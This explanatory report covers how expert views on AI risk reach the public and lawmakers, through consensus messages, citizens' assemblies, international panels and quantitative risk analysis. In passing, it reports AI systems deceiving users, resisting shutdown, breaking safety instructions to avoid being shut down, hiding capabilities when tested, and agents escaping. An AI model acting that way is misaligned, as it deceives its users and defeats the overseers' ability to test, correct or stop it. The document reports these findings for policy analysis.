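Consensus messaging is closer to informing, because it tells people what share of experts agree. The usual climate message is that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. Such messaging is meant to close what psychologists call the consensus gap, the difference between how much scientists agree and how much people think they do.

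Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, in which people who are told about the scientific consensus on climate change first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. According to the model, they then become more convinced that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for public action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* reported a national experiment in the United States that found changes at each step.

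The later steps look weaker in a much broader test. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* covered 10,527 people and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The consensus message reduced misperceptions by 0.47 standard deviations, which would make the average person who saw it more accurate than roughly 68 percent of those who did not. Its effect on worry was only 0.05, which would make that person more worried than 52 percent, and could be due to chance. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

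Consensus messaging did well at improving understanding, though these results might disappoint a campaigner. People came away with a more accurate idea of what scientists think and were left to decide for themselves how worried to be. It also worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on those with right-leaning views, so it doesn't seem to divide people further.

### What an honest message about AI would say

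Most questions about AI have no equivalent of the 97 percent consensus among climate scientists. A campaigner could accurately say that most AI researchers want more safety research, but people would probably then ask how likely a catastrophe is. On that question, the campaigner could draw opposite headlines from AI Impacts' latest survey by citing different halves of the researchers.

Choosing either headline would be especially misleading because of how people use such figures. *The gateway (mis)belief model* explains that people are generally thought to process consensus messages using the rule of thumb that consensus implies correctness. The rule works well when nearly all experts agree for good reasons, but if people apply it to a bare majority, they will treat an open question as settled.

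An honest message could show the whole distribution of estimates. Out of every 100 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, about 49 gave extinction or permanent disempowerment less than a 10 percent chance, 25 gave it between 10 and 25 percent, and 26 gave it 25 percent or more. The message should also give the survey's date and its low response rate. A row of 100 human figures in three colours would show the distribution and fit on a phone screen.

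A distribution shows what experts think but not why, so readers would also need a sentence or two on the main reasons for high and low estimates. But Koehler found that people who read one comment from each side judged the degree of consensus less accurately, even when they could see the numbers. Explaining the reasons without attributing them to two opposing experts might avoid this problem, but this is a guess.

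Some people could also conclude from such a wide spread that the experts know nothing and are all safe to ignore. Others might become less worried, since the median American in Rethink Priorities' survey gave extinction a higher chance than the median researcher did. An organisation has to accept that result if it wants to inform the public, but will probably leave the distribution out if it wants to alarm people.

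The experiments on AI described above did not test whether showing people the distribution of experts' estimates improves their understanding. The closest is the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who included some appeals to consensus and concluded that tangible messages about risk were more effective. But they asked which messages people found compelling, and a distribution could teach people something without moving them. A proper trial would randomly assign people to see the distribution, the one-sentence extinction statement or nothing. A few weeks later, the researchers would test what all three groups knew about the experts' estimates and how worried they were.

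### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Some organisers give people days to learn about a subject. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing materials on the subject, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. For its forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) had an advisory committee vet the briefing materials. It also gave both surveys to a control group that took no part in the discussions, to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news.

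A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members and runs for longer. Organisers choose the members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population, and the members write recommendations together.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted draw among the 177 selected the 40 members. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The draw partly corrected for this, but it could not include people who had not replied.

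The assembly's members heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, about the history of AI, how it works and what it consumes. Two members of parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty with them, and Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++ also spoke. The assembly then agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

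Loss of control over AI was not among the assembly's five main issues, although 63 percent of the survey respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members touched on it in their preamble by asking for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. They may have cared more about other issues, but the choice of speakers may also have influenced them.

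At the end, the Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, whereas the Harvard audience had become more worried. The difference may be because people tend to move towards the views they hear. The Swiss members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, which suggests that the tone was neutral. The score is weaker evidence that the content was balanced, because people new to a subject can't easily notice that an argument is missing. Organisers of an assembly on the expert debate would therefore need researchers from each of the main positions to check the briefing materials. They would also need to test members' knowledge at the end, as well as ask for their opinions.

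Deliberative polls on AI have mostly dealt with products and specific laws. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a deliberation on AI chatbots and examines gains in knowledge as well as changes in opinion. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The law does not cover generative AI, so the poll can reveal little about how people respond to the debate on advanced AI, whatever its results.

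A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also thought the public needed to better understand what agents can do. Company executives welcomed the forum, but the announcement does not mention any company changing a product as a result.

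The Swiss report also names no decision that followed from the assembly's proposals, which it calls a working basis for further reflection. It appeared only three months after the assembly met, so it is too early to call this a failure. In Ireland, politicians are still asking for an assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee included one in the 85 recommendations of its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and recommended it again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The best-known assembly that led to a decision was also Irish. In 2017 it recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and voters backed this in a referendum the next year. Parliament had set up that assembly and required the government to respond to its recommendations, a requirement that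 neither EPFL nor a group of companies can impose.

Assemblies are also slow and expensive, as DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* acknowledges while arguing for their benefits. Improving forty people's understanding of AI does not visibly change the results of a national poll. Everyone else benefits only if they hear about the assembly and trust it, or if it leads to better laws. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a proposal for a standing assembly in Britain, which could at least return to the subject as AI changes.

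The most ambitious proposal is a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments. Landemore (2026) called for it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang and published eleven days after Amodei's essay on pacing. They argue that companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but don't trust one another to do so, and that evaluators engaged by the companies cannot reassure a rival. They want the assembly to be a witness that all sides find credible. Informing its members would not be enough for this, since the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust a group of strangers more than they trust each other's inspectors.

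## How scientific advice on AI reaches lawmakers and officials

The members of the Swiss assembly had four days to learn about AI. Lawmakers, who would have to turn such proposals into law, rarely have that long. They hear about the expert debate from companies, campaigners, their own parliament's researchers and international panels of scientists, who each choose what to pass on.

### What lawmakers know

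Few surveys of lawmakers exist, and those are already old. YouGov questioned a representative sample of British MPs in May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The technology news site DIGIT reported a sample of over 100 MPs, which implies a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. New members took about half the seats in the 2024 general election, so the survey does not describe the current parliament.

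Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They questioned 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Overall, 52 percent said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent said they would. The officials had little reason to study the subject, since 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face a decision on AI in the next few years. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

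Both surveys measured how informed politicians felt, which may differ from how informed they were, as it did for the public in Bryson Gillette's poll. Zambia's parliament surveyed all its members and staff and found uneven knowledge of AI and significant gaps in their awareness of how it is governed, according to the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI* (Bar Siman Tov, 2025) presents data showing that parliaments' attention to AI has recently grown dramatically. But members can talk about AI without knowing what AI researchers disagree about, and no survey of lawmakers appears to have covered those disagreements.

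### What campaigners report

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published much more detailed accounts of what lawmakers know. The group has a stake in these accounts, because it attracts support by showing that lawmakers need its briefings and respond to them.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings that García Martínez held as a ControlAI policy adviser between late 2024 and May 2025 with members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of ChatGPT. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to research AI. One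 parliamentarian told her that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it.

By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. If her account is right, many British lawmakers did not know the fact from which the argument about loss of control starts, though they might soon have to vote on the issue. However, her percentages are estimates from conversations, and the lawmakers who agreed to meet her may know more or less about AI than their colleagues.

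ControlAI asks the lawmakers it meets to sign a statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction, calls superintelligence a danger to national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 lawmakers, about 9 percent of all parliamentarians, had signed by 5 May 2026. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. They calculate that nearly half of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI also contributed to an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, which the House of Commons had not yet considered when they wrote. In late July, Fortune (2026) put the number of supporters at more than 125.

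A lawmaker's signature shows what she endorses but very little about what she understands. García Martínez recommends presenting the 2023 statement with its list of signatories, so that the claim comes from famous scientists and chief executives instead of a stranger. This is good advice for persuading lawmakers, and it may lead to a proper explanation. But a lawmaker could sign without learning how divided AI researchers are about the chance of extinction.

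British technology ministers hear about AI mostly from industry. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 meetings about AI between outside organisations and ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside industry had 28 in total. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of public consultations on AI in three countries, says more generally that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI. A technology ministry also meets companies about investment and data centres, so many of the 314 meetings may have had nothing to do with risk.

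Lawmakers get advice on AI from several sources. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The House of Lords Library, which researches subjects for members, had also written a briefing for the debate. A few weeks earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had questioned two American professors, Ethan Mollick, who works on the uses of generative AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of an existential catastrophe (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). A committee that hears two witnesses can explore their views in depth, but won't learn from them how many other researchers agree.

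### Two international panels

Governments have set up two international bodies to summarise the whole field. The older one, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the February 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to that edition.

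The writers circulate drafts to the advisory panel and to outside reviewers, including some from AI companies and civil society, and decide which comments to accept. The independent experts, led by Bengio, have full discretion over the content, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. They summarise evidence without recommending particular policies. Where experts disagree, the writers describe the competing views.

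The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published its preliminary report on 1 July. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, by 117 votes to 2.

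The United States and Paraguay voted against the UN General Assembly's appointment of an artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American objection that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese members.

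Minkara notes that the members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. But Ukraine abstained and said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

The panel's mandate also limits what its members may say. They summarise and analyse existing research, and their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the mandate, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. This leaves a large gap in its coverage of catastrophic risk.

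The UN panel first met in March 2026 and finished its report within about three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 shorter meetings online. Editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel on substance. In its account of the process, the panel mentions no outside review before publication, but it promises to consult external experts more widely for later reports. Parts of the report show signs of haste. In the disclaimer, for example, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous".

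When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it. The preliminary report deals with such differences mainly in its disclaimer that there is broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this how many members doubted a given finding.

The panel is better at reporting disagreement between studies. For example, it presents a fall of roughly 15 percent in the relative employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. It also explains that economists' forecasts differ because the economists make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work.

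The executive summary is much vaguer on catastrophic risk. It says the gap between improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. A minister who has to rank AI against floods and pandemics in a national risk register would need one, or at least a range.

The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel cites the report repeatedly, including in its main statement of the evidence dilemma. An official who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not treat them as independent confirmations.

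### The evidence dilemma as an argument

The evidence dilemma has become the most influential idea in both reports. It is an argument for early action that starts from the premise that evidence about AI arrives late. The UN panel supports this premise well, citing a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Companies know most about their own systems and largely choose which test results to share with governments. Some AI models may recognise when they are being tested and could then hide what they can do.

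The second premise is that some harm is hard to reverse. The panel's report gives the example of a developer publishing online the weights of an AI model, which are the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards out of them.

People usually conclude that governments should act before they have proof. Guterres did so when he launched the report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel itself said only that the dilemma was "serious but not insurmountable".

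The conclusion also depends on a third, often unstated premise that acting early would do more good than harm. Even if evidence comes late and damage is irreversible, that does not justify adopting a measure that doesn't work. The panel's findings support this premise less than the other two. The panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely include measurement of their real-world effects. It lists the instruments' effectiveness among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

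Opponents of early regulation argue that the rules may be wrong and hard to undo. They can cite David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a similar dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but doesn't know what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Rules can also become hard to change, because companies and officials organise their work around them. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles to 4 miles per hour on country roads and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The limit still applied when motor cars arrived, and Parliament did not raise it until 1896.

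Early rules can also miss the main danger. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations.

Lawmakers can act on uncertain science by writing rules that expire or change as evidence comes in. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. They built in regular scientific reviews and later tightened the limits several times. Conditions were favourable, though, because chemists had explained the basic mechanism in 1974 and few companies made the chemicals.

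Governments could also begin with measures that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports and testing by outsiders. The UN panel points to incident databases at the OECD and MIT, and to an EU requirement for providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These measures are fairly cheap and would be useful whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an extreme danger. They also ease the dilemma, because evidence would arrive sooner.

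For catastrophic risk, the most important reply is that a parliament can repeal a bad law, at some cost, but nobody can reverse a million deaths. This is a strong reason not to demand proof before acting, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on protection. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $200 billion. On average, the rule pays for itself if the chance without it is above 2 percent. A government that could not recover from the disaster might reasonably adopt the rule at a lower chance. Two people who accept the evidence dilemma could still disagree about the rule if one puts the chance at 0.01 percent and the other at 5 percent.

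### Advice from inside parliament

International panels write for every government, so they can't tell a committee what a particular clause of its bill would do. The best-known attempt to provide that kind of advice was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972, partly to avoid depending on the president's experts.

A congressional committee would ask the office for a study. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. The office's staff wrote the study with help from an advisory panel of outside experts and interested groups, and sent drafts to external reviewers. The finished report set out several policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

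Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans had won both chambers and promised to cut spending. Its budget was only about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies duplicated other agencies' work and often took a year or two, by which time Congress might already have voted. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. The office had a balanced board and did not make recommendations, but this was evidently not enough to protect it.

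Two other congressional agencies do part of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly, mostly from existing research. The Government Accountability Office formed a larger science and technology team in 2019 and has since published assessments of generative AI. But it has no board drawn equally from both parties and chambers to choose its studies, and its main job is still auditing federal spending.

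The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 members of the House committee that drafts spending bills proposed $6 million to do so, and a group from both parties introduced a bill to modernise the office, but neither succeeded. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, instead recommended strengthening the two existing agencies and appointing a science adviser to Congress. A revived office would need to work much faster than the old one to be useful on AI. It would also have to hire people whom AI companies can pay several times as much.

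European parliaments have tried other arrangements. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is known for briefings of about four pages, reviewed by outside experts. For the small teams García Martínez described, these are more suitable than a report of several hundred pages. In France, members of both chambers lead the studies with expert help, so some of the knowledge stays with people who vote on laws. The German Bundestag has paid an outside research institute to run its technology assessment office since 1990. Denmark's Board of Technology, famous for involving ordinary citizens, lost its public funding and legal status as a public body in the early 2010s and now operates as a private foundation.

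All these offices have an advantage over a campaigner because they don't need the lawmaker to sign anything. Like the international panels, however, they are limited mostly to what AI companies publish. A regulator's technical staff may have legal powers to demand more information.

### How far the climate panel is a model

People often propose an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. The UN's panel on AI has already adopted the IPCC's principle of informing policy without prescribing it, but it works very differently.

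The IPCC's authors do no new research for its reports. Governments and organisations nominate them, and a bureau of scientists selects from the nominees. For the first volume of the latest assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 sources and dealt with about 78,000 comments from experts and governments over several drafts. Government delegates then went through the summary line by line until none objected, while the authors checked that the wording still matched the underlying chapters. A full assessment takes five to seven years.

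That is too slow for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would double at least ten times in six years, making the tasks at least a thousand times as long. The trend may well not last, but even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. In its July summary, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. By then, at the same rate of doubling, AI could be completing tasks roughly three to six times as long as when the first report came out.

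Requiring agreement on every line creates another problem, because people who disagree can usually settle on a weaker sentence or leave the subject out. In 2007 the IPCC gave a range for sea-level rise that excluded possible faster flow from the ice sheets, because scientists did not yet understand it well enough to estimate it. The report said so, but many readers saw only the range. AI experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, which is what many governments most want to know. Forty scientists who had to agree on one sentence about it would probably write only that a catastrophe "may" happen. They could instead each give an estimate and publish all the estimates with their reasons.

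The IPCC also has better evidence to draw on than the UN's AI panel. Climate scientists can check one another's temperature records, and the IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed studies. The AI panel's sources include web pages from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because companies often publish their findings there first. If the panel waited for peer review, its conclusions would be more reliable but much more out of date.

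The IPCC is slow, but in return it gets a commitment from governments. A delegation that has approved a summary cannot easily call it foreign propaganda a year later. The UN panel gave up this commitment when it kept full control of its text, and the United States had objected to the panel before it had written anything. But approval doesn't bind a government permanently, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it was withdrawing from the IPCC too.

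Both AI bodies are trying to publish more than once a year. Bengio and colleagues published two short updates in autumn 2025, between editions of their report, and the UN panel plans briefs on urgent subjects such as child safety and the effectiveness of governance. These publications will help lawmakers only if they or their staff have time to read them.

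## How a risk analysis of advanced AI is carried out

The UN panel's report gives no probability for a catastrophe from AI. Risk analysts try to estimate such probabilities, or to work out what a government can sensibly decide without them. The analysts took most of their methods from nuclear power, where engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened.

### Three questions

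*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? An analyst answers by listing scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of the damage, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as that whole list.

They drew this list as a risk curve to keep rare disasters distinct from frequent minor harms. The curve shows, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly describes risk as a probability distribution of outcomes, and contrasts this with qualitative assessments, which describe risk with adjectives such as "small".

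AI companies mostly test for hazards, by measuring what a model can do. To assess the risk a hazard poses, an analyst also has to know who can use the model, what they want and what obstacles they face.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished between two ideas that people call probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of pumps that fail to start. They used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.05 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a marked ticket from a basket of 1,000 tickets, 50 of them marked. On this definition, an analyst can give a probability for something that has never happened, and Kaplan and Garrick thought that people with too little data had to use this kind of probability.

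### Event trees and fault trees

American regulators used to argue that even the worst reactor accident would have almost no consequences, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core could breach those barriers in a large reactor. Regulators then needed numbers to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an article by members of the research organisation SaferAI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimates in 1975 in the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400.

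Nuclear engineers analyze risk with two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traces what could happen next. It splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure, and each path ends in a different amount of damage. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces its possible causes. At each step, the engineer notes whether one cause is enough or several must occur together.

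Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails one time in ten. If the pumps are independent, both fail one time in 100, and the core melts about once in 100,000 years. But the fault tree may show that both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails one time in 50. Cooling then fails about three times in 100, and the estimated risk triples. A third pump would only reduce this to about two in 100, while a second power supply would reduce it to about one in 100.

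The commission later set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, counting all such paths together.

WASH-1400 gave doubtful probabilities but identified the right things to worry about. One technical adviser had asked at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", and the commission partially rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. Events of this kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

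Critics also objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete, so a low estimate of total risk is weak evidence of safety. Garrick later called this the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He and Kaplan had proposed adding a scenario called "other" and estimating its probability partly from the fact that no unlisted scenario had happened yet.

Estimating the risk of unforeseen accidents from past experience works better for reactors than for AI. By a simple textbook rule, if something has not happened in *n* years, the chance of it happening next year is one in *n* + 2. After 3,000 years of reactor operation without an unforeseen kind of accident, the chance of one in the next year of operation is about one in 3,000. After four years of widely used chatbots, the chance is one in six, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

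Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe two more obstacles in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The first is that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power network into generators, breakers and transformers. The second is that AI systems, unlike pumps, can develop ways of failing that nobody drew on the tree. They write that, to a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

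### A worked example

This example is invented, including its numbers. An analyst looks for hazards and finds that a new AI model is good at discovering flaws in the software that runs power stations. She builds a scenario in which a hostile group decides to attack a country's power grid, uses the model to break in and causes a long blackout. Twenty groups could carry out such an attack.

She then estimates each link, first without AI. Each group has a 0.1 probability of attempting an attack in a given year, and each attempt has a 0.02 probability of succeeding. For 20 groups, that gives an average of 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. With AI, she raises the probability of an attempt to 0.15 and the probability of success to 0.05, which gives an average of 0.15 successful attacks a year, or about one every seven years. Each successful attack costs $2 billion, so the expected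 yearly loss rises from $80 million to $300 million.

In about 86 years out of 100 the country would lose nothing, and in the others it would lose $2 billion or more. The finance ministry needs to know this as well as the average annual loss of $300 million, which the country would never see in any single year.

The separate links also show that the increase comes more from a higher success rate than from more frequent attempts. With AI, attempts are 1.5 times as frequent and 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

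The analyst is least sure of the success rate with AI. To test how much it matters, she varies it from 0.02, the rate without AI, to 0.20 and holds everything else fixed. She also considers a safeguard that would cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of success.

| Success rate with AI | Successful attacks a year | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Saving minus cost |
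|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | $120 million | $60 million | −$40 million |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | $300 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | $1.2 billion | $600 million | $500 million |

The safeguard costs more than it saves in the first row and far less than it saves in the last, so the decision depends on one uncertain input, the success rate. The safeguard pays for itself if that rate is above about 0.033. The analyst therefore only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 0.033, and a trial attack on a copy of the grid's software might be enough to find out.

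Varying one input at a time can be misleading, however. If one attack in five succeeded, more groups would probably try. If the probability of an attempt doubled to 0.3 as a result, the expected loss in the last row would be $2.4 billion.

The analyst also compares the risk with a threshold. Suppose the government has decided to tolerate at most one successful attack every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The risk is below this threshold without AI, but above it in every row with AI. The government would therefore have to act even in the first row, where this safeguard costs more than it saves. The safeguard lowers the three rates to 0.03, 0.075 and 0.30, and only the first is low enough. In the other two rows, the government would need a stronger measure to meet the threshold, though it might accept this safeguard if it only compared costs with savings.

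### Asking experts for the numbers

An electricity company may have records of past break-ins but none of attacks that used an AI model released last month. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models for AI must therefore rely heavily on expert elicitation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses for reactors.

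Elicitation takes much more work than an opinion survey. In one procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first works alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss one another's figures and reasons before each answers again alone. The discussion can expose misunderstandings, and the second private round makes it easier to disagree with whoever spoke most forcefully.

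An analyst can preserve the disagreement between experts, which averaging their answers would hide, by running a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each link from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times, which produces a spread of possible losses. Analysts can also give some experts more weight than others. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do well are given more weight.

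### Published models of AI risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used SaferAI's general method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model has the same four factors as the grid example: the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the damage. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors without AI, then how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity tests.

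The best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing had the largest percentage increase. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

However, a panel of human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. For the other scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

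In the scenario that both the humans and the AI model estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The humans also made mistakes. For example, one apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave a number three times lower for attacks with it.

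In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the risk, the AI model's rationale was that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. But its estimates also had narrower ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI, which removed some of the rare and very expensive outcomes and so lowered the average. The apparent reduction in risk may therefore be partly an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint their disagreements.

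Some readers of SaferAI's article doubted the method. One argued that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if SaferAI asked them directly for the yearly damage, because they could then allow for things the multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable kind of attack and companies improving their defences in response. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give only a total may each be imagining a different attack. It conceded that its models treat the factors as independent and that it had not yet compared the two approaches. It plans to use direct estimates of the total to check the detailed ones. For loss of control, where the steps are much harder to specify, it is developing a more qualitative method.

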